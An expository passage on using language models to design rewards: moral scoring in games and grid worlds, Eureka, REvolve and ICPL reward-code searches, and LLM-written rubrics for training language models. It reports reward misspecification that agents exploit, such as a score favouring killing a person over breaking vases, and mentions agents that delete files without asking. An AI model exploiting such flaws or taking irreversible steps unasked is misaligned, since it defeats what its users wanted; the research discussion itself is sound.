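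The agent's conscience was RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers had further trained on human judgements of everyday actions. It read each possible action as a sentence beginning with "I" and estimated how immoral it was. They used the estimate in two ways. The first was a reward penalty, which deducted 0.5 points whenever the agent did something RoBERTa considered immoral. The second was in effect a ban, which lowered the agent's own estimate of the action's value by 10 points so that it would almost never choose it. They also replaced RoBERTa with a perfect judge, which looked up the team's annotations. Without any conscience, the agent's harmful acts had a total severity of 3.13 per episode. The conscience reduced this to:

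| Judge | Penalty in the reward | Ban on the action |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2.15 | 1.90 |
| Perfect judge | 1.26 | 0.13 |

The ban based on RoBERTa reduced harm by 39 per cent and barely affected the agent's progress, although the agents completed less than 4 per cent of a game on average. RoBERTa was only 63.4 per cent accurate on a hard test of moral judgement, and current models would presumably do better. But even with perfect judgements in the reward, 40 per cent of the harm remained.

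One reason may be that the penalty was too small. If a game gives one point for a theft, the agent still gains half a point after the deduction. A larger penalty might have worked better, but the agent would still have had to commit harmful acts to learn that they lose points, whereas the ban reduced such acts from the start of training. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, a reward has the advantage that it can take into account what happened after the action. RoBERTa's only input was a sentence such as "I take the lamp", which doesn't reveal whose lamp it is.

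### Adding up moral scores

Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, put an LLM's moral scores directly into the reward. An agent earns 100 points for crossing a small grid to fetch a key and reach a door. Wang described the consequences of encountering objects on the way, such as "breaking a vase", and GPT-3.5 rated each one from −10 to 10. When a vase stood on the shortest path, an ordinary agent broke it in 215 of 300 test runs. The agent with GPT-3.5's scores, which also checked neighbouring squares before moving, never broke it.

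In a second grid, one path to the door led through ten vases and the other through a person, whom the agent would kill. GPT-3.5 gave −3 for breaking a vase and −10, the lowest score on the scale, for killing someone. The returns, leaving aside a small cost for each step, are:

ten vases: 100 − 10 × 3 = 70

one person: 100 − 10 = 90

The reward is therefore higher for killing the person than for breaking the vases, and this would be true with only four vases. GPT-3.5 judged each event sensibly and gave killing someone the worst score available. But because the scale limits how bad a single event can score, the penalties for several broken vases can add up to more than the penalty for a death. When Wang asked GPT-3.5 to compare the two whole paths, it chose the one that broke the vases. Training then favoured the actions on that path, and by the end the agent no longer killed anyone in the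 test runs.

Another problem appears in Wang's experiment on social norms, where the agent could take a shower, change its clothes or eat a hamburger on its way to the door. GPT-3.5 rated how appropriate each action was in public and in private. In the public version the agent went for only the hamburger, and in the private version it went for all three. The ratings were reasonable, but using them as positive rewards gave the agent a reason to do things that were merely acceptable.

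Wang compared GPT-3.5's ratings with those of 15 people, who broadly agreed with it on four of five events. The ratings differed on the fifth, eating in public, because GPT-3.5 rated it as eating in a restaurant and some of the people rated it as eating on a bus. Five events are too few to validate a model's moral judgements, and the event descriptions already stated what was wrong.

Some newer work avoids parts of these problems. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) includes a prompt for scoring violations of moral rules or laws from −10 to 0. Acceptable behaviour gets 0, so it could not become a goal in itself, but a killing would get −10 at worst, which is still a smaller penalty than four broken vases at −3 each. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of actions, one of which breaks a social norm,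 without stating the norm. This is closer to what a designer needs than a test on descriptions that already contain the word "killing".

Other researchers don't use an LLM as the judge when they know the rules. *NormGym* (2026) trains language models to act within social norms, and the simulated environment determines whether they have broken one. This removes the LLM judge's mistakes, but each action still receives either full reward or none, so a permitted but slow action gets the same zero as a collision.

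*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) comes closest to the case of the car and the cyclist. Its agents play a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Agents rewarded only for completing the task did poorly. Agents also rewarded for being predictable, respecting shared values and recognising who has the advantage did about as well as LLMs prompted with the same principles. No LLM had to score the agents' behaviour during training, but someone first had to identify the three principles and write them as reward terms.

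## Having a model write the reward as code

An LLM that scores behaviour has to read about every episode, or at least compare enough of them to train a second model. A designer can instead ask it to write the reward function before training starts. The LLM reads a description of the task and a list of the variables that the simulator records, and it returns a program that adds up several terms:

r = Σ rᵢ = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n

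For the car, r₁ might reward a sensible speed, r₂ closeness to the waypoints and r₃ steady steering. Such a program takes almost no compute to run, so it can score every step, and people can read it before they train anything on it. But the LLM has to predict what an agent will do rather than judge what it did, and it has to turn loose priorities into exact numbers. If the speed term can reach 30 points per step and the steering term only 1, constant swerving has little effect on the car's return.

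### From templates to free-form code

In *Language to Rewards* (2023), one LLM fills in a template that describes how a robot should move, and another turns the description into calls to reward terms that engineers wrote beforehand. A user can watch the robot and correct it with further instructions. The template keeps the code simple but limits what the LLM can specify.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built a template of this kind for a simulated humanoid that was supposed to run as fast as possible. The LLM asked for a torso height h of 1.1, a speed v of 3.6 and an angle θ to the target of 0, which amounts to this reward:

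r = −|h − 1.1| − |v − 3.6| − |θ|

The template offered only target speeds, so the LLM had no way to reward running "as fast as possible", even if it could interpret the phrase correctly. A humanoid running at 5 therefore scores 1.4 points less per step than one running at 3.6. Agents trained on this reward did no better than agents rewarded directly with the fitness function.

*Text2Reward* (2023) gives the LLM a compact description of the environment as Python code and lets it write any reward formula rather than fill in a template. People can then watch the trained agent and say what should change, and the LLM revises the reward code.

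Ma and colleagues' method, Eureka, also lets the LLM write freely, but automates the revision. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each one that runs, scores the agents with a fitness function, and returns the best reward function to GPT-4 with a summary of how training went. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions, and the cycle continues for five rounds in total. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task, using up to 400 reward functions for each task.

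The summary lists the value of every term at intervals during training. If a term barely changed, the agent evidently could not improve on it. In the prompt, the researchers tell GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or drop a term that stays constant, shrink a term that is much larger than the others, and start again if the success rate stays near zero. When they replaced the summary with only the fitness scores, GPT-4's average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Some of Eureka's ability to design rewards therefore comes from practitioners' know-how, which the researchers put into the prompt.

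One of Eureka's rewards was for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's first draft used a sensible variable, the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, but added it to the reward, so the hand earned more the further away its fingers were. The search corrected this in a later version by replacing the distance d with exp(−10d), which is highest when a finger touches the object.

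The same later version contains a term that GPT-4 named "angular velocity penalty". Whenever the object's rotation speed ω is above 0.5, it subtracts:

0.2 × exp(−5(ω − 0.5))

The penalty is about 0.12 points at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.001 at 1.5. It shrinks as the object spins faster, which is the opposite of what its name suggests. This may have done no harm, since the hand is meant to turn things. But a designer who approved the program based on the names of its terms would have misunderstood what it does.

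### What Eureka's success depends on

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, comparing its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Eureka's rewards did as well or better on 24 tasks, and the average improvement was 52 per cent. The training settings favoured the human rewards, because the designers had tuned the settings for those rewards. But Eureka could try hundreds of candidates and keep the one that did best on the measure used in the comparison.

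That measure was a formula in every case. People had written it for each task, and it usually checked much less than the task description asked for:

| Task description | What the fitness function measures |
|---|---|
| Make the humanoid run as fast as possible | Progress since the previous step |
| Open the cabinet door | Whether the door's position exceeds 0.39 |
| Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | Whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket |

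GPT-4 had to propose rewards that were good enough for the search to get started, and the formula determined which ones were best. GPT-4 therefore didn't need to know what people want from a humanoid or a kettle. Under the formula, a hand that held the kettle's spout over the bucket would count as a success even if it poured nothing in.

Much of the improvement came from the selection. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 first drafts, and the best of them did worse than the best reward after two rounds of 16.

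Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by human experts on nine tasks. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts', and the correlation tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively and still led to much better performance than the experts' rewards did. The researchers suggest that experts' rewards are further from ideal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for a different reward to do better.

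A weak correlation makes it less likely that Eureka succeeded by reproducing human judgement. It doesn't prove that the two rewards favour different behaviour, because shaping can change a reward's values a great deal without changing which policy is best.

Ma and colleagues also started some searches from the experts' rewards. On every task they tried, the result beat both the experts' reward and the one Eureka had found without help. Their explanation is that designers generally know which variables matter, which is mostly common sense, but are less skilled at building a reward from them, which takes specialised experience. Booth's experiment with the hungry and thirsty agent also suggests this. If the explanation is right, people supplied the common sense in these searches and GPT-4 supplied the skill at building rewards, which is the reverse of what we would expect from the argument for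 commonsense priors.

Eureka's most striking result was a simulated hand that spins a pen between its fingers, which Ma and colleagues say nobody had managed with a manually designed reward. Spinning a pen takes somatic tacit knowledge, but the reward only had to score the result, as it would for riding a bicycle. The hand learned the finger movements by trial and error. The researchers first trained it to turn the pen to random orientations, then to follow the sequence that makes up a spin. A hand trained on the sequence from the start never completed a cycle.

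In a last experiment by Ma and colleagues, a person described in words what was wrong with the humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward in response. The researchers then showed 20 people unfamiliar with the project two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the humanoid from the original search. A large majority preferred the one that had learned from human comments, even though it ran a bit slower. Its gait was safer and more stable, but the fitness function measured forward progress and didn't take this into account.

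LEARN-Opt, a method from November 2025, does not need the hand-written formula. An LLM chooses performance measures from a description of the system and the goal, and the search uses those measures to select rewards. This saves the designer work, but LLM-written code now both supplies the reward and evaluates it. If the LLM treats a spout near a bucket as pouring, its reward will encourage that behaviour and its measure will count it as success. A good score is therefore evidence that the LLM's code captures what people wanted only if people also check the resulting behaviour.

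### How REvolve puts people in the loop

In REvolve, Hazra and colleagues have people select the reward functions instead. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and an agent learns to drive with each. People watch recordings of the agents in pairs, choose the better driver, and tick boxes to show which aspects of the driving were satisfactory and which need improvement. GPT-4 then writes the next 16 reward functions based on the most successful ones. Seven generations produce 112 reward functions, each with its own trained agent.

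The method borrows two operations from biological evolution. In a mutation, GPT-4 receives one reward function and rescales, rewrites or discards a single term. In a crossover, it receives several reward functions and combines their best terms into a new one. For example, it can combine the terms for steering from one reward with the terms for lane keeping from another. Eureka has no crossover because it revises only the best reward from each round and discards the others. In both operations, GPT-4 also receives the people's comments and a record of how each term changed during training.

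To use people's choices as a fitness function, Hazra and colleagues convert them into Elo scores, a system best known from chess. If agents A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the expected probability that a judge prefers A is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After A wins a comparison, its score rises by K × (1 − E_A) and B's falls by the same amount, where E_A is the chance of A winning predicted from their scores and K is a constant that sets how fast scores move. With K = 32, an agent gains 16 points for beating an equal and about 24 for beating an opponent rated 200 points higher, because that result was less expected. Apart from the scale, Klissarov and colleagues used the same formula for E_A to turn Llama 2's preferences between NetHack messages into a reward. Only the differences between Elo scores from the same set of comparisons are meaningful.

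People also contribute by putting hints in the prompt. The driving prompt specifies that the car must not stay inactive and should keep as close as possible to the centre of the road. The first hint guards against a problem with the published rewards Knox and colleagues examined, which scored a parked car highly, so GPT-4 did not have to identify that problem itself.

The prompt also lists the variables that the code may use and forbids GPT-4 to introduce any others. The driving reward has nine inputs:

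- the car's two coordinates
- its current speed
- whether it has collided with anything
- its last four steering actions, as one list
- its distance from the nearest recorded point on the road
- the reading of its forward distance sensor
- two counters, for the steps in the current episode and the steps overall

Nothing on this list records how hard the car brakes, how much room it leaves to the side, or whether the object ahead is a cyclist or a wall. If a judge objected to a close pass, GPT-4 could only change something related, such as the speed term, which might or might not make the next cars pass cyclists more gently.

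Hazra and colleagues applied the same method to a simulated humanoid. They told GPT-4 that success depends on speed and that the movement should be more human-like. The humanoid's state consists of up to 376 numbers, such as joint angles, velocities and contact forces. GPT-4's training data may include a great deal about how people run, but the model has to express that in joint angles and forces, and hardly anyone describes running that way.

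### What happens to a comment

In the driving experiment, human comments led to changes in the reward code. In one example, the judges were satisfied with the car's collision avoidance, lane keeping, consistent speed, and handling of junctions and turns, and gave a negative rating only for smooth steering.

The reward function already had a bonus for smooth driving. It was based on σ, the standard deviation of the last four steering actions, and a constant c that sets how quickly the bonus declines:

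before: exp(−c × σ/0.1)

GPT-4 concluded that this bonus wasn't sensitive enough, and squared the ratio:

after: exp(−c × (σ/0.1)²)

With c = 1, the two versions compare as follows:

| Spread of steering, σ | Bonus before | Bonus after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

The new version penalises small corrections less and large ones more. This matches GPT-4's stated reasoning that drivers naturally make minor adjustments. The reasoning is sensible, and nobody had told GPT-4 to treat small and large movements differently.

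GPT-4 also wrote that squaring would give the learning algorithm a sharper signal, which is only partly true. With c = 1, the new bonus changes faster than the old one when σ is between about 0.04 and 0.17, but above that range it is nearly flat. Reducing σ from 0.3 to 0.2 adds only about 0.02 points, compared with about 0.09 under the old formula. The new bonus could therefore help less than the old one early in training, when the steering is worst.

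The example also shows which knowledge came from people and which from the model. GPT-4 proposed smooth steering before anyone mentioned it, so the idea came from its prior or from the steering variable in its list. The judges reported that this car was still not smooth enough, but not how much movement is too much, or when. A judge who disliked the car's twitching just before each bend had to tick the same box as one who disliked its wandering on the straight, so the feedback did not distinguish the two complaints.

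Checkboxes make comments easy to collect and compare, but whoever wrote the list had to decide in advance which aspects of driving people might care about. A reward designer faces the same problem. If the list has no box for frightened cyclists, a judge who notices one can only prefer the other video, and GPT-4 would learn that this reward lost but not why.

### Testing the hypothesis

Hazra and colleagues used the same kind of human judgement to compare five drivers. REvolve Auto runs the same evolutionary search as REvolve, but with an automatic fitness score in place of people's choices and comments. The version of Eureka used here did receive human feedback. The last column shows the share of comparisons that the REvolve agent should win, based on the Elo gaps.

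| Driver | Elo score | Expected share won by REvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1586 | 48% |
| REvolve | 1575 | – |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 57% |
| Eureka | 1499 | 61% |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 74% |

Judges should prefer the REvolve agent to the expert's agent in about three comparisons out of four, and to a human driver in almost half. The hypothesis was about LLMs guided by human feedback, so the most informative comparison is with REvolve Auto, which received none. The agent with human feedback is rated 46 points higher, so judges should prefer it 57 times out of 100.

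That advantage is modest and uncertain. In 100 independent comparisons between two equally good agents, one of them would often win 57 by luck. It would take about 200 comparisons for 57 per cent to fall outside the range that chance usually produces. The results also come from only two random seeds, and a gap of this size could easily change with a third or fourth. Booth's experiments showed how much the ranking of rewards can depend on the training set-up.

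Most of REvolve's lead over the expert-written reward doesn't depend on human feedback. REvolve Auto, which has no human judges, was already 132 points ahead of the expert's reward, about three quarters of the full 178-point lead. It also scored 30 points higher than Eureka, which used a simpler search but had human feedback. The way a method keeps, mixes and revises its candidates evidently matters a good deal, and that part of the gain doesn't come from implicit knowledge.

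The comparison also doesn't show which kind of human feedback helped. People chose which rewards survived, and GPT-4 used their comments to revise the rewards, but REvolve Auto had neither the choices nor the comments. A version with choices but no comments would show whether GPT-4 had turned the comments into better code or the judges had picked out good drivers from a varied set. In the second case, the knowledge of good driving would have come from the judges, and any generator of varied rewards might have been enough.

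The agent's near-tie with human drivers needs similar caution, because judges saw only the situations that came up in the recordings. When Hazra and colleagues moved to a new and busier environment, the agent lasted 135 steps, compared with 1,000 for a human. This doesn't necessarily mean that the reward was wrong, since a reward can penalise collisions correctly while training still fails to produce a driver who can avoid them in heavy traffic. But it shows that a judge's preference for one recording over another is weak evidence of how either driver would cope elsewhere. A human driver can use everything she knows about other road users on a new street, and the agent had learned little of this.

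The results are therefore compatible with the hypothesis but support only a narrow version of it. People's judgements appear to have improved the rewards somewhat, on matters that were visible in a video, covered by the checkboxes and expressible in the nine variables. Current models write far better code than GPT-4 Turbo, which Hazra and colleagues used, but they would have to work with the same variables and checkboxes.

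### Learning from choices alone

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an LLM does with no feedback, which is needed to separate its grasp of a task from what it learns through feedback. The method, in-context preference learning, works much like REvolve but needs less human input. GPT-4 writes six reward functions per round for five rounds. After each round, someone watches the six resulting videos and picks the best and the worst, without explaining why. GPT-4 then sees the code behind both, along with records of how training went, and tries to write better reward functions.

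A person needs five comparisons to find the best of six videos and four more to find the worst of the remaining five. Five rounds take 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners at the end takes another four, for a total of 49. Older methods that learn a reward from people's preferences start with no knowledge of the task and may need thousands of comparisons.

Yu and colleagues first let the task's own fitness formula pick the best and worst candidates, as a stand-in for a person who never makes mistakes. GPT-4 never saw the formula or its scores. They later repeated five of the tasks with human volunteers. In the comparison without feedback, GPT-4 simply wrote 30 reward functions, and the best one counted. Higher scores are better throughout, including for the quadcopter, whose score is its distance from a target with a minus sign:

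| Task | Best older method, 15,000 comparisons | LLM without feedback | Formula picks | People pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter hovers at a point | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Four-legged "ant" runs | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid runs | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow robot hand turns an object | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro robot hand turns an object | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

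Yu and colleagues emphasise that their method needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than the older ones. Judging by the table, most of this saving comes from what GPT-4 already knew. With no comparisons, it did better on all five tasks than the older methods did after 15,000. For the Shadow hand, about 70 per cent of the improvement over the best older method came before any feedback.

Some of that could be memory rather than understanding, since the benchmarks and their rewards are public. Ma and colleagues, who used the same tasks, consider this unlikely because the benchmarks appeared around or after the time GPT-4's training data ended. Yu and colleagues point out that feedback improved the results, which would have been impossible if GPT-4 had recalled a perfect reward from the start. But GPT-4 could still have recalled a fairly good one.

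Feedback from the formula then added a clear improvement for the ant and the Shadow hand, and less for the rest. This is the best evidence here that an LLM can learn from choices alone. The LLM had to compare pairs of programs, work out what the preferred ones had in common, and write a new program with more of it. In the running tasks, early rewards focused on forward speed, while later ones also rewarded an upright posture and penalised jerky movements.

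When real people picked instead of the formula, the average improvement over no feedback fell from 27 per cent to about 18 per cent. More than half of that improvement came from the quadcopter, which was already hovering very close to its target. The other four tasks improved by an average of about 9 per cent, and two of them by only about 1 per cent. On all five tasks, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the results without feedback.

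Each score in the table is the best of five repetitions, so a single attempt would usually score lower. The trials with human feedback also used GPT-4o, whereas the figures without feedback match those from the earlier experiments with a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the newer model might account for part of the improvement.

People predictably did worse than the formula on these tasks, because the formula defined success and a person watching a video can only estimate which ant is fastest. Human judgement should be more useful where no formula exists. To test this, Yu and colleagues designed a task in which a humanoid has to jump like a real person.

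GPT-4o's rewards often produced what the researchers call a leg-lift jump, in which the humanoid raises one leg, pushes off with the other, and lowers the raised leg to stay in the air longer. A formula that measured height would have rewarded this jump because it gets the humanoid off the ground. The volunteer who guided the search rejected it, and in the first round preferred a humanoid that appeared to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it took off.

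An earlier version of the paper, *ICPL* (2024), reports that 17 of 20 new volunteers preferred this jump, which a volunteer had guided, to one from an LLM that had received no feedback. The comparison was fairly demanding, because a volunteer had chosen the other jump as the best of 180 attempts. Telling the LLM which attempts to build on evidently helped more than only picking the best from a large set. However, all 20 people compared the same two videos, so their votes don't show how often the method would succeed with a different volunteer or task.

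This is nonetheless the clearest case of implicit knowledge ending up in a reward. The volunteer recognised a failed jump as more promising than a successful one without having to say why, and the LLM turned a handful of such choices into code. The knowledge wasn't necessarily tacit, since most people could say "use both legs" if asked. It also came from the volunteer. GPT-4o had surely been trained on text about jumping, but its first attempts included the leg lift, and it needed a person's preferences to move towards something that looked human.

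The method also depends on what a person can see. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because volunteers couldn't tell from the video whether it was obeying. The carsick passenger's complaint would be equally hard to judge, since a recording doesn't show how a bend feels. Volunteers also had to wait several hours between rounds while new agents trained, and with the car they would have to wait that long to find out whether their last choice had made it drive more considerately around cyclists.

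## Having a model write the marking criteria for other models

The agents described so far drive cars, play games and move robot hands. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, whose actions are their answers to prompts. A program can check the answer to a sum, but not whether a story is good or a travel plan suits the travellers. When a program can't check the answer, developers increasingly base the reward on a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge, usually another LLM, uses to mark each answer.

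People can read a rubric before training starts, as they can with a reward written in code. But a rubric's criteria aren't limited to the variables a simulator records, because an LLM can apply them. A criterion can refer to anything that can be described in a sentence, such as whether a plan would tire the people who follow it.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as a weighted sum:

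r(x, y) = Σ wₖ s(cₖ, x, y)

Here cₖ is a criterion, wₖ is its weight, and s is the judge's score for it, often 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a user asks for a two-hour walking tour of an old town for a group of elderly visitors, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes about two hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Describes at least five sights | 1 | 1 | 0 |
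| Includes places to sit and rest | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 2 | 4 |

Plan B earns 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 4 points, so training would favour plans like it. Without the last criterion, plan A would win by 2 points to 1, and training would favour tours that exhaust the visitors. The user didn't mention places to sit, so whoever writes the rubric has to think of them.

The formula also allows for penalties. In Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* (2026), a criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, and the program divides the total by the sum of the positive weights. Without a penalty, plan B would score 4/5, or 0.8. If the rubric deducted 2 points for a long flight of steps and plan B included one, its score would fall to 0.4, the same as plan A's.

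Experts can write good rubrics, but a developer may need a different one for each of thousands of prompts. Many developers therefore have an LLM write the rubrics, so what the reward includes depends on the LLM's common sense.

### Criteria from models and from experts

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs write marking criteria for other models. They used 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, with one answer in each pair already labelled as better. The prompts included everyday chat, programming, science and safety.

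The researchers kept only difficult pairs. In some, the instruction had several requirements, some of them unstated. In others, the worse answer looked better because it was at least one and a half times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident. In the rest, the judge had to find faulty reasoning that it could not detect from the conclusion alone.

Nine experts wrote the reference rubrics. They saw the instruction but neither answer, so they couldn't tailor their criteria to the better answer. For each instruction, two experts independently wrote a rubric, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions and removed anything subjective or inessential. Most of the final rubrics had four to six yes-or-no questions. The researchers give the walking tour for the elderly as one example of what an instruction can leave unsaid, since it calls for rest breaks and accessible routes.

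Each LLM then judged the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the experts' rubric. The figures show how often it chose the better answer:

| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric | Gain from experts' over own, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
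| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |

Without a rubric, DeepSeek scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, presumably because it chose the longer or more polished answers. Using a rubric it wrote itself raised its accuracy by 19 points, but five of the other six models gained less than 5 points from theirs. Replacing a model's rubric with the experts' added about 26 points on average, and the newest models gained nearly as much as the oldest.

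Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves. If the experts' rubric has M items and the model's rubric matches H of them, its recall is:

rubric recall = H / M

If U of the model's K items match nothing in the experts' rubric, its hallucination rate is:

hallucination rate = U / K

Suppose the experts' rubric for the walking tour requires two hours, five sights, places to rest and a route without steps. A model's rubric requires two hours, five sights, opening times, a map and a friendly tone. It includes two of the experts' four criteria, so its recall is 50 per cent. Three of its five criteria are not in the experts' rubric, so its hallucination rate is 60 per cent. Across five published methods for generating rubrics, recall ranged from 26.3 to 53.8 per cent and the hallucination rate from 54.1 to 76.2 per cent. The method with the highest recall started from broad criteria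 that people had chosen.

### Supplying a criterion and applying it

Writing more criteria did not make up for the missing ones. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent when Zhang and colleagues increased the number of rubrics it generated for each prompt from 4 to 32. Asking the models to revise their rubrics didn't help either. Yet Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 per cent with only two randomly chosen criteria from the experts' rubric, far more than any model reached with its own rubric.

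LLMs are therefore much better at applying a relevant criterion than at coming up with one. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric required correct arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3 per cent over one that asked. The model could surely have stated that savings depend on the interest rate, but it left this out of its criteria. SimpleToM found a similar gap, as models that correctly identified that Mary could not see the mould still judged her as if she could.

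People did little better with a poor rubric. Two people judged a random 100 of the pairs, and so did Gemini:

| Judge | Experts' rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Changing the rubric altered accuracy by about 30 points, while changing the judge altered it by less than 10. A developer who has people do the marking but lets an LLM write the criteria would therefore lose most of the benefit of involving people. Testing people without a rubric would also have been useful, since they might have noticed the missing interest rate if nobody had told them what to look for.

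LLMs also make mistakes in applying good criteria. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an answer had to name a real National Football League quarterback and be written as a screenplay. The judge noted that both answers failed the first requirement, then chose one because it met four of the five criteria. This can happen with any weighted sum, because an answer that fails an essential criterion can make up the points elsewhere.

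Outside these difficult pairs, Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark students' chemistry answers against criteria from their university course. The model agreed with the human markers on 78.0 per cent of 819 decisions, and on 80.7 per cent when given five marked examples. In their test on research reports, two LLM judges disagreed on 27.9 per cent of the criteria that called for critical analysis, about twice as often as on those that called for lists or detail. A judge can easily check for a rest stop, but has to interpret a criterion such as "suitable for a frail visitor".

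### What the 26 points measure

The gap is large partly because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that were likely to expose it, some because LLM judges had reasoned badly about them and others because the worse answer looked better. On ordinary prompts, where the more careful answer is often also longer, a model's own rubric might do almost as well as an expert's. The figures show that LLMs can miss important criteria, but not how often this would make a reward inaccurate in practice.

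The reference rubrics also reflect the views of a small group. All nine experts had experience in evaluating language models, and the team included doctoral students in computer science, but they may never have planned an outing for an elderly relative. Recall measures how closely a model's criteria match the experts', so a model that listed toilets along the route would get no credit for it if the experts had forgotten them.

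"Hallucination" is therefore a harsh name for a criterion the experts did not include. The matching was also strict, so a criterion somewhat broader than the experts' counted as unmatched. In a separate analysis, an LLM rated each criterion's necessity from 1 to 5. It gave the lowest rating to 17.9 per cent of the criteria from models and 10.1 per cent of those from people, though the average ratings were close, at 3.68 and 3.83. Most of the models' extra criteria seem to have been reasonable requirements that did not decide which answer was better.

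The accuracy figures are less open to this objection, because the preferences came from the original datasets and the experts wrote their criteria without seeing the answers. Their rubrics still led to the preferred answer about 85 per cent of the time, which suggests that the rubrics captured more than the taste of nine people.

The prompt may explain part of the gap. For the results in the table of seven models, the researchers told each model that it was a specialist in following instructions and asked it to break the instruction into its parts. They mentioned implicit constraints, but their examples were answering every sub-question and keeping to the context, while the experts' guidelines included the example of the tour for the elderly. The same models might have done better if the researchers had asked them who would use the answer and what could go wrong for those users.

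### Rubrics that were good enough to train on

Loye, Su and colleagues report more encouraging results in *RUBAS* (2026). They trained language models that act through software tools, such as programs that search the web or manage files. For each of 2,353 tasks, GPT-5.1 wrote a rubric covering which tools the agent may use, what information it may pass to them, whether its final response is safe, and whether it helped the user. The researchers set the rubric's weights, giving helpfulness, for example, a weight of 3 for harmless requests and 0 for harmful ones.

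Training on these rubrics reduced the average risk score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 52.7 to 15.9 per cent over four safety tests. A simpler reward, which checked only whether the agent refused or used permitted tools, reduced it to 24.2 per cent. The model's score on a test of ordinary tool use fell slightly, from 83.7 to 79.5 per cent. In one case, when a user asked the agent to "clear unnecessary files", most of the models trained in other ways deleted files at once, but the one trained on rubrics asked for confirmation. People would normally expect an agent to check with them before an irreversible step, even if they hadn't told it to.

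Loye and colleagues also checked the rubrics on 200 tasks. Rubrics from GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen model led to broadly similar scores for the same behaviour. Rubrics revised by people were generally stricter, mainly because the models' criteria had been too permissive or too vague. GPT-5.1's rubrics came closest to the revised ones, with a weighted average error of about 0.11.

This seems to contradict RubricBench, but the models had an easier task. The researchers had already divided good behaviour into four areas and supplied templates for GPT-5.1 to fill in, such as one that requires the agent to call a particular tool. Programs then checked every criterion except whether the agent had refused, which also left little room for error in applying the criteria.

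The comparison with people is also less demanding. Someone who revises a draft can easily tighten a loose criterion but may not notice that one is missing, so the revised rubric could still omit what the models missed. Similar scores from three models don't rule this out, since Strimling and colleagues found that different models make many of the same mistakes about social norms. The one consistent difference was that people's version was stricter, as one would expect if the models had left things out.

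Having a model choose the weights caused less trouble than having it write the criteria. When GPT-5.1 weighted the four areas for each task, the trained agents were at most 3 points less safe than with the researchers' fixed weights, and about equally useful. This suggests that GPT-5.1 could weight these areas by importance reasonably well once someone had named them.

### Learning criteria from expert work

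If LLMs fail to think of the right criteria, they might find them by studying what experts produce. Li, Jin and colleagues tried this with scientific writing in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). They removed a section from a well-written paper and had an LLM write a replacement of about the same length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the LLM's section to the original in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 generated from instructions, the LLM's section won every time.

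The rubrics made the judgement worse by giving credit for each of the paper's claims, methods and results that appeared in the section. An LLM that squeezed the whole paper into its introduction scored well, while the human author lost points for details she had left out on purpose. Choosing what to leave out is part of her skill, but a finished paper doesn't record those choices or the reasons for them.

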